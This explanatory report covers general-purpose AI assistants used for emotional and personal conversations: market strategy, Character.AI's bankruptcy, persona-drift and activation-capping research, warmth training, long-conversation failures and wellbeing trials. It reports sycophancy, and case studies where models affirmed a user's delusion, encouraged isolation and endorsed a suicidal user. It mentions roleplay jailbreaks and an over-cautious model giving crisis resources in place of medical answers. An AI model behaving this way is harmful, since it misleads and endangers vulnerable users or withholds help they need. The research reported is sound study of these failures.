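Personalisation gives developers another reason to build one assistant for many uses, because information from one use can improve another. *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet* describes how an assistant could book a table and later remind the user to avoid dishes that upset their stomach last time. Separate restaurant and health apps would each hold only part of that information. In court, Turley gave the example of a program that could find a pair of shoes a user might like, based on information it already had about them. Memory also makes it harder for users to switch, since a rival assistant would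 have to start without that information.

Evidence from the Google case is mixed. In his remedies ruling in *United States v. Google LLC*, the federal judge Amit Mehta (2025) found that Google used data from its users at every stage of running its search engine, and that its contracts had deprived rivals of such data. But he found no evidence that Google's larger store of user data made its AI answers better than those of its competitors, in a passage quoted by Lima-Strong (2025) in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. That finding concerns data pooled from all users, so it leaves open whether an assistant becomes more useful to one person as it remembers more about that person, which is what OpenAI was counting on. Remembering more would plausibly help with a stomach complaint, but less obviously with a marriage, where a summary of last month's quarrel could just as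 well mislead the model.

### The race to be asked first

Turley told the court he had often argued to colleagues that distribution, the ways a product reaches people, was "existential" for ChatGPT. He feared that if other assistants came preinstalled and ChatGPT did not, consumers might think those were the only ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025). OpenAI's strategy document also called for letting people choose ChatGPT as the default assistant on any phone or computer.

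The search market shows how valuable it could be for an assistant to become people's default. Google paid phone makers, network operators and browser developers to make its search engine the default, and about half of all US queries came through the access points covered by the disputed contracts. An assistant in a similar position would receive each request before any specialist service did. Leaving out a use is therefore risky for a developer, because a user who goes elsewhere for help with a cover letter might stay there for everything else. Mehta concluded that AI companies in general were trying to turn their chatbots into a super assistant for "any task".

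Defaults had not decided the race by early 2025, however. Mehta's ruling includes Google's own estimates of how many queries each assistant received a day, as of 28 March that year:

| Assistant | Daily queries |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion |
| Meta AI | Over 200 million |
| Gemini app | About 140 million |
| Grok | 75 million |
| DeepSeek | 50 million |
| Perplexity | 30 million |

Meta had put its assistant inside Facebook and Instagram, yet it received about a sixth as many queries as ChatGPT, which people mostly had to seek out. Turley agreed, when questioned by one of Google's lawyers, that ChatGPT had grown to that size without paying anyone to distribute it. He also had a reason to stress ChatGPT's weakness, because he was testifying for a remedy that would give OpenAI access to Google's search data. Still, the race is well documented as a motive on both sides. The Justice Department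 argued that Google was paying "enormous sums" to make Gemini a default on phones, and Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for the Gemini app as well as for search.

### How the companies' aims differ

Google has described Gemini mainly as an extension of what the company already does. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, testified that the app would expand Google's ability to meet people's "information needs", and that some of its uses would have nothing to do with search as people now think of it. Microsoft has used warmer language. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI business, introduced a new version of Copilot in October 2024 under the title *An AI companion for everyone*. A year later he argued that companies should build AI for people and avoid making it seem like a person, so by "companion" he evidently meant a constant helper rather than a simulated partner.

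In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described an AI that knows its users deeply and helps them reach their own goals, including being a better friend. He contrasted this with companies that, in his view, mainly want AI to automate work. Meta's product for this purpose is Muse, an agent that carries out tasks for its users. Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

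OpenAI has moved the same way. Thibault Sottiaux, who now leads work on ChatGPT, has described the goal as a "personal agent" that helps people "across everything in your life", Digital Trends reported in 2026, citing the Financial Times. The result so far is Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and extended them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. These agents broaden the product by acting for users as well as answering them, and they need more of a user's private information to do this well.

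xAI chose a different kind of breadth with Grok's companion characters. The best known, Ani, is a flirtatious animated woman. This amounts to a companion app inside a general assistant, and the company put it there deliberately.

Anthropic has put more emphasis on work. When it published its first figures on emotional conversations, Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* noted that most people still used Claude for work tasks and for creating content. But people also talked to it about their career worries and relationships. A developer can evidently get a good deal of personal use without seeking it, though its aims probably affect which kinds it gets. Romantic roleplay is very rare on Claude, and is probably far more common among people who open Grok to talk to Ani.

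### The collapse of Character.AI

If breadth is an advantage, specialist products should struggle. The best-known one, Character.AI, let people talk to thousands of characters, many of which played friends, therapists or lovers. Its maker, Character Technologies, had once been worth more than $1 billion, but on 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

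Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company called AI entertainment "costly to develop and grow". The company said these costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, had left it without enough cash to continue in its present form. CBS News's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) recounts that families had sued after teenagers who used the platform harmed themselves or died by suicide. The company had settled several of these cases earlier in the year.

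The Character.ai auction ended on 2 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winner as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid over $32 million for the brand, apps, AI models and other assets. Disney is to pay a further $20 million to license some of Character.ai's intellectual property and acquire certain legal claims. Both sales need court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. Smirks and Pangs had existed for less than three weeks. After a judge insisted on knowing who was behind it, Smirks and Pangs named an investment firm, Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

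Much of the dispute has been about users' conversations. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale, arguing that the data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Character.AI replies that the buyer will run the platform, not trade in data, and that accounts belonging to under-18s will not transfer. Adults' chat histories will transfer so that they can keep their characters and continue their conversations. The seller, at least, expects that users would miss their histories, which gives some support to the idea that memory keeps people attached to a product.

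It's harder to say what the bankruptcy shows about specialists. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) draws a conclusion about the whole industry, on the grounds that the company had made its product worse and was still burning through cash. If that is right, general assistants have the same problem but richer investors. Character.AI also had an unusually young user base and unusually serious lawsuits, so its failure is weak evidence about companion apps for adults. Hundreds of other companion apps were still active in 2026, many presumably far cheaper to run because they rent their models.

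Specialising itself does seem to have one disadvantage, which is that a company can't easily restrict its main use when that use becomes dangerous or draws lawsuits. The developer of a general assistant can restrict one use and keep most of its business. OpenAI, for example, could shelve a planned adult mode and still sell help with coding. Character.AI had no other business to rely on, because its product was the conversations that caused the trouble.

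### Which personal uses did anyone plan?

Developers clearly designed for some personal uses. xAI built Ani to flirt. Character.AI set out to entertain people with characters, although users turned some of them into therapists. OpenAI planned for ChatGPT to manage calendars and buy gifts. It also wanted the assistant to have emotional intelligence, but in the legible parts of its strategy, that quality serves practical tasks.

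Emotional support and life advice look more like uses that companies discovered than ones they planned. By 2025, Sam Altman was saying that young people used ChatGPT as a "life advisor", according to Open's *Transforming ChatGPT*. Axios called Anthropic's June 2025 study of emotional conversations the company's first formal acknowledgement that people used Claude this way. Neither company needed to advertise these uses, but they can hardly have been surprised by them, since people had confided even in ELIZA.

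A developer may not intend people to use its assistant for personal conversations. But once it has counted those conversations, each decision it makes about memory, tone or unprompted messages is also a decision about them, even if the feature is meant to help with tasks such as managing a calendar. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published such counts by September 2025. After that, they could no longer treat emotional use as a surprise, and how their assistants respond to it became a design choice.

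## Does a model behave differently when a conversation turns personal?

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how firmly three models kept to their default assistant persona. The models kept to it during coding and writing, but moved away from it when users talked about emotional troubles. A model's record on coding and general knowledge may therefore be weaker evidence of how it will treat someone in distress than it would be if the model kept to the same persona whatever the subject.

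### How to measure distance from the assistant

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the current word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an activation. This list is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues wanted to know where the assistant lies in that space compared with other characters. They used three open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

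The team drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. In every role the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which different characters would answer differently. That made 1,200 answers per role. A second language model weeded out answers in which the role had not come through, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They also recorded the model answering the same questions as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

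v = (average activation as the assistant) − (average activation across the other roles)

For any new reply with activation h, the projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the reply lies towards the assistant end.

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles varied most, without using the assistant's own answers. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Pushing activations along the axis changed what the models wrote. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named Alibaba. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo.

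The role of therapist is fairly close to that of the assistant. When the team pushed pretrained models, which had no assistant training, towards the assistant end, the models more often described their job as therapist or consultant. So if a model drifts during a therapy-like conversation, acting like a therapist is probably not the cause.

The axis is a useful scale, but probably not the only possible one. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from assistant to roleplay and explicitly does not treat it as unique. Its results suggest that a model switches into roleplay partly through the same internal features it uses to tell stories.

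### Four kinds of conversation

To see how the models moved along the axis in use, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject, they invented five users and gave each one twenty topics, which produced 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Another language model played the user, and the researchers repeated everything with three different models in that role (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) in case one behaved oddly. People read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

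The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. All three models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

The model's drift seems to follow mostly from the user's latest message rather than build up slowly. The researchers took 15,000 user messages, turned each into a numerical summary of its meaning, and tried to predict from it where the model's next reply would fall. The summaries accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its inner experience, and requests to write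 in a distinctive voice moved it away. Each message also reflects the conversation before it, so this analysis can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation.

If the latest message matters most, a practical question should return a model to its usual assistant character. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it went along with unethical requests. After the user asked for several ordinary how-to explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range. It then refused about half the time when asked about getting a fake passport. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant about a divorce and then about a spreadsheet may be talking to a somewhat different character by the second message.

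### From drift to harm

Leaving the assistant character need not be harmful, since a user might want a poem in a pirate's voice. Lu and colleagues tested whether it is linked to harmful answers by having Qwen, Gemma and Llama play each of the 275 roles for one turn and then asking 440 harmful questions. The further a model was from the assistant end after the first turn, the more often it gave harmful answers, and models near the assistant end very rarely gave any. The correlation (r) was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also matters, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both lie about equally far from the assistant.

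These correlations come from roleplay prompts followed by requests for things like ransomware advice. They don't show how often a model that drifts while comforting someone goes on to harm them. For that, the paper offers only case studies:

- A user insisted that Qwen was conscious. Its early replies were cautious, but after the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it answered "You're not losing touch with reality" and praised the user as a pioneer.
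- A user told Qwen about a trauma and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with the user forever, encouraged the isolation and missed a possible reference to suicide.
- A user grew attached to Llama, which began to claim a special relationship. When the user wrote of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea.

In each case the model had moved well away from the assistant end by the time it gave its worst replies. A person or another model wrote the user's side to imitate behaviour that might lead to trouble, so the cases show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

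### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift by changing the activations while the model was writing. Their rule, activation capping, is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose v has length 1, the current projection is 2 and τ is 5. Then ⟨h, v⟩ − τ = 2 − 5 = −3, and the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3 times v means adding 3v, which raises the projection from 2 to 5. If the projection had been 7, the difference would have been +2, the smaller number would have been 0, and h would have stayed as it was. The rule therefore acts only when a model strays, and it changes only the part of the activation that lies along the axis.

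The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the recorded projections, which was close to the typical value for the assistant. They applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and did not report results for Gemma. They tested the rule on 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, in this case by assigning it a harmful character. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary says roughly 50%. Overall scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few rose slightly with some settings.

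This is a good result for such a small change, but it still leaves many harmful responses. Before capping, the jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time, so after a 60% cut, roughly a quarter to a third would still work. The team also chose the layers and threshold that did best on these same tests, which probably makes the result look better than it would on new ones. None of the four tests covered fiction or roleplay, where a user may want the model to leave its usual voice, so we don't know how much capping would impair those uses.

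The evidence for emotional conversations again comes from the case studies, which the researchers replayed with the same user messages and capped activations. Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion or the isolation, and Llama recognised the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. A replay can't capture how real users would have reacted to the different replies. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) re-ran the conversation about consciousness on Qwen and found that capping only during the model's own turns was enough to keep the model near the assistant end. This partial replication covered one model and one conversation.

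None of the three models was among the most capable when the study appeared, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Lu and colleagues warn that a single straight line is unlikely to capture everything about the assistant's character. Applying the method to a commercial product remains an open problem.

### Training a model to be warm

A model's manner can drift unintentionally, but developers also change it on purpose. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how a warmer manner affects accuracy. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online and had GPT-4o rewrite every answer in a warmer style, with more empathy and validation but the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself. Human raters confirmed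 that the new models came across as warmer.

The team next asked each model, before and after warmth training, questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest rise in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in general knowledge (4.9). The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.

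The researchers also added a personal remark to each question, or a mistaken belief ("I think the answer is London"), or both.

| The user's message | Extra errors in the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

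Sadness widened the gap between the warm and original models by 60%, while anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no significant difference. In the paper's example, a user who feels low says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. This sycophancy was worst for unhappy users, who may be the least able to check an answer.

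Almost any further training can damage a model, so to test whether warmth was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold-trained models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

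Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They argue that the fair comparison is a model trained on the original, unrewritten answers. Using a larger sample from the same source, they trained small versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek on neutral and warm answers. Across three of the question sets that both teams used, accuracy fell by about 6 points on average with either kind of training. They conclude that the drop came mainly from the mismatch between old chat logs and the test questions.

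This is a serious objection for small models, but it doesn't settle the matter for large ones. Shi and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues found signs that their smallest model was more easily damaged. The objection also doesn't easily explain why cold training, which used the same conversations, did little harm. Concise answers may suit quiz questions, though, which would have given the cold models an advantage unrelated to emotion. It will remain uncertain how large an effect warmth itself has until someone trains large models on neutral, warm and cold versions of the same data.

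Shi and colleagues also found that emotional messages can improve a model's answers on one task and worsen them on another. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, every model they tried did better on a test of honesty, but accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five of six cases. The original Llama's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes gave the user crisis-support resources instead of answering the medical question. This is excessive caution, which is almost the opposite of flattery.

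A developer may be able to avoid some of the loss in accuracy by making the tone depend on the question. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every case cut its accuracy on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best score of the eight prompts that Shi and colleagues tried. But even under the best of those prompts, the model showed sycophancy in 89% of cases on a separate test, so the right tone alone doesn't stop it from agreeing with users.

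### Long conversations

Personal conversations can also run for hundreds of messages. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT gives a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later it might give an answer that breaks the company's own rules. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI had found an updated GPT-5 to be more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, when *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for risks that emerge gradually.

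Some of the best outside evidence comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which collected the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave other models excerpts of up to 20 messages and had each model write its own reply to every user message. Another model judged the replies. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm. When the same excerpts were preceded by 350 earlier messages, the failure rate was 41.1%.

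The latest message was the same in the replays, so the earlier history must also have an effect, even though a model's position was found to depend mostly on the latest message. This effect seems to involve more than a model copying its own past mistakes. When Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the behaviour had already appeared, each extra 100 messages still raised delusion-related replies by about 4 points and replies that built a bond with the user by about 6. The estimates for long histories come only from conversations that lasted that long, and these may have been more difficult from the start. The judging model also agreed with human raters only 78% of the time.

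Newer models did better in these replays, but not consistently. GPT-4o gave delusion-related replies 50% of the time, while the later GPT-5.4 did so 16% of the time. Among Claude models, the larger and newer Opus 4.7 built bonds with users in 27% of replies, twice the rate of Haiku 4.5. Moore and colleagues picked stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would encounter.

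### Does good behaviour on tasks carry over?

Part of the decline is unrelated to intimacy. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations and found that some drifted substantially from their usual persona in long coding sessions, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Coding therefore does not always keep a model in character, although the shorter simulations of Lu and colleagues might suggest that it does. A single reminder largely restored the assistant's usual manner. In health dialogues, *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models abandoned correct answers as users kept raising other possibilities. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites research in which task performance fell by an average of 39% when instructions were spread over several turns. A test with only one question and one answer would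 miss all of these problems.

But the user's emotional state also seems to matter. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Simulated users in good mental health, who wanted the same kinds of thing from the chatbot, got significantly fewer concerning replies. The model playing the user was trying to provoke a failure and stopped once it judged that it had one, so the method produces some of the rise over time, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two groups of users.

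Some safe behaviour seems to carry over to personal conversations. The warm models that made more mistakes with sad users still refused openly harmful requests as often as the originals. In the replays by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave replies that facilitated harm less than 1% of the time, but actively discouraged harm in only 63% of cases where it should have. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will probably refuse them from an unhappy user too. It is much less certain that the model will notice when a user is in danger, or disagree with someone who wants comfort, and tests on ordinary tasks rarely require either.

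A general assistant doesn't have to do badly in personal conversations. In the simulations of Weilnhammer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful behaviour). Claude had also played the users, but it still had the lowest score when GPT-5 played the users and judged the conversations. GPT-5 came second with 3.02, although both are capable general assistants. To find out how a model behaves in personal conversations, a developer has to test it in long conversations with distressed users, because coding and exam scores don't measure this.

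## What does a friendly assistant do to its users' wellbeing?

Researchers can judge from a transcript whether a model answered a lonely person well, but to learn whether that person is less lonely a month later, they have to follow people over time and, ideally, randomly assign them to different versions of an assistant. A team from MIT and OpenAI did this with ChatGPT, varying how people talked to it and what they talked about. Another team, from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, varied how strongly the model encouraged users to form a relationship with it. In both trials, a month of short daily conversations changed average wellbeing very little, though some people became more attached to the assistant.

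### A month with ChatGPT

In the MIT and OpenAI trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 adults talked to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes with three kinds of conversation. The modes were text, a voice with a neutral, professional manner, and a more expressive voice. Some people received a personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life". Others received a non-personal one, for example about how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest chose their own subjects.

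Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), socialising with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life. The dependence questions covered distress at being apart from the chatbot and feeling a need for it.

Over the month people became very slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. No group went without ChatGPT, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

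For the same amount of use, both voice groups ended the month a little less lonely and less dependent than the text group. These advantages disappeared with longer daily use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. Text conversations were the most emotional, with about 47% of the model's messages expressing empathy, compared with 29% in the neutral voice.

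People used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day on average, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. The clearest pattern was that those who used it for longer ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, with more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But this is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign how long each person used ChatGPT. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have felt lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT for longer, and adjusting for first-day scores couldn't account for that.

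The effects also depended on the kind of conversation. For the same amount of use, people with personal prompts ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but also less dependent. Heavy users were at greater risk of dependence in the non-personal group, where dependence rose more steeply with daily minutes than among people who chose their own subjects. But socialising fell less steeply in the non-personal group.

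The dependence result is a problem for limiting assistants by topic. A rule that made ChatGPT more reserved whenever someone mentioned a break-up would not help a person who came to depend on it by asking about history or work. Fang and colleagues suggest that such people may be losing confidence in their own decisions rather than looking for comfort, but they did not test this.

The finding is also only partly experimental. The researchers assigned the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and people who spend twenty minutes a day on non-personal prompts may differ from those who spend as long on personal ones. Dependence was low overall, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week, so "greater dependence" may often mean a score just above the bottom of the scale. The result is a good reason to watch for heavy use in every domain, but it is weak evidence that practical questions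 make people dependent.

Even the comparisons between assigned groups have a weakness, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for minutes of use, which the assignments themselves affected. People assigned the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, while people assigned text averaged 4.4. The adjusted results therefore don't compare the groups exactly as random assignment made them.

### Whom people want to talk to afterwards

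*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same trial to study a different outcome. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with, and whether they would choose a human. They could choose both.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI (before → after) | Would choose a human (before → after) |
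|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice of subject | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The topic of conversation made a large difference to whether people became more willing to confide in an AI, and this comparison doesn't depend on how long they chose to talk. Willingness rose among people who could talk about anything, although only about a tenth of their conversations were mainly about emotional support, but it didn't rise among those who discussed only non-personal subjects. Limits on personal conversation might therefore slow this shift while doing little about dependence among heavy users.

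One weakness is that the personal group began 11 percentage points more willing to choose AI than the non-personal group, a gap that chance would rarely produce with about 330 people in each. The researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, after many had dropped out or missed too many tasks. These losses may have made the groups less alike. Adjusting for each person's initial preference helps, but it can't correct for every difference.

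Two further experiments, one in 2025 with GPT-4o and one in spring 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, tested the effect of a single conversation. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Regardless of their choice, the researchers randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Participants rated the AI clearly above the human listener only if they had asked for an AI. But talking to the AI made them more likely to want one next time, whatever they had originally asked for. Seventy per cent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person.

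The human listener in these experiments was a stranger, which is a low standard for comparison. A friend who knows the person's history might do much better. The participants also answered straight after the chat, and saying they would choose an AI doesn't show that they would contact friends or family less often.

### What OpenAI found in ordinary use

OpenAI ran a second study alongside the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). It used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. The study concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken interface, and compared a random sample of the mode's users with "power users", who on at least one day were among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages. It also surveyed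 4,076 users.

Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs. Very heavy use again went with self-reported signs of dependence. These results suggest that, at least among voice users, the most emotional use is concentrated in a few people. Message counts alone can't show this, and an average for all users would hide most of what a developer needs to know about those few people.

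The two studies also disagree about whether people are more emotional in voice or text conversations. In ordinary use, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where the researchers assigned the mode, text conversations were more emotional. The simplest explanation is that people who want to talk about their feelings tend to choose voice, and that voice itself does little to make them emotional. Similar self-selection could explain much of the link between heavy use and loneliness.

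### Turning friendliness up and down

The trial from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute treated friendliness like the dose of a drug. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a direction v in its internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour. They found it by training on about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking answer with a reserved one. While the model processed a conversation, they changed its activations h at one layer to

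h + λv

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. With a positive λ it jokes, claims feelings and experiences, talks about itself and shows a personal interest in the user, while with a negative λ it becomes formal and distant. The researchers used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In their tests, a user could largely undo a system prompt instruction by asking the model to talk like a close friend, but steering kept the model at its set dose.

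Two trials involved 3,534 British adults. In the longer one, 2,028 people signed up for a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers randomly assigned the topic of conversation and whether the model had a memory, as well as the dose. Half the participants discussed emotional subjects such as health, careers and relationships, while the other half debated British policy with the model. Half also had a model with a memory, in the form of summaries of their earlier conversations, while the rest started each conversation afresh.

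After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the reserved ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Nearly half of the change came from people getting tired of the friendly versions, whose ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session. The rest came from people warming to the reserved ones, whose ratings rose by about 0.19 points per session.

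Developers often train assistants using ratings of single answers or short exchanges, which are collected when friendliness is most appealing. A reward model trained on these ratings would probably make an assistant friendlier than its users would want after a month.

The table shows average effects over the month, except in the last two rows, which show effects at the end of the month. Health is in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another, and everything else is in points out of 100.

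| Outcome | Friendly compared with reserved | Emotional compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

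The subject of conversation raised reliance about three times as much as the model's manner did. This seems to conflict with the MIT and OpenAI trial, where personal prompts were associated with less dependence, but the questions were different. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people acted on the AI's advice and wished they could consult it between sessions. Someone could do both without feeling distress when it was unavailable.

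Participants grew more attached to the model even as it appealed to them less. Each Friday, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the friendly versions, and it rose over the month in every group, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood. At the end, 44% used their own time to say goodbye to the model. People were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after one session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

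Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" growing while "liking" declines, a pattern psychologists know from addiction. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a friendly version instead of a reserved one, one additional person will grow sadder at parting while enjoying the conversations less. For friendly emotional conversations compared with reserved political ones, the figure is one in 11. The classification is far from a diagnosis of addiction, since it counted even slight upward or downward trends and 23% of all participants fit it.

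Users' engagement, attachment and wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of friendliness (λ = 0.5). The friendliest version put some people off.

### No gain in health, and little effect of memory

The friendly model had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Its estimated effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm from friendliness over four weeks. For social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, the estimate was 0.04, also compatible with zero. People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly version, but this effect shrank over the month.

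People who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated British policy. When Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had had only one session, the emotional group looked no different and the policy group looked better. The gap may therefore reflect a benefit from the debates rather than harm from talking about feelings. But the comparison between the two trials was not randomised, so it is not enough evidence to recommend policy debates.

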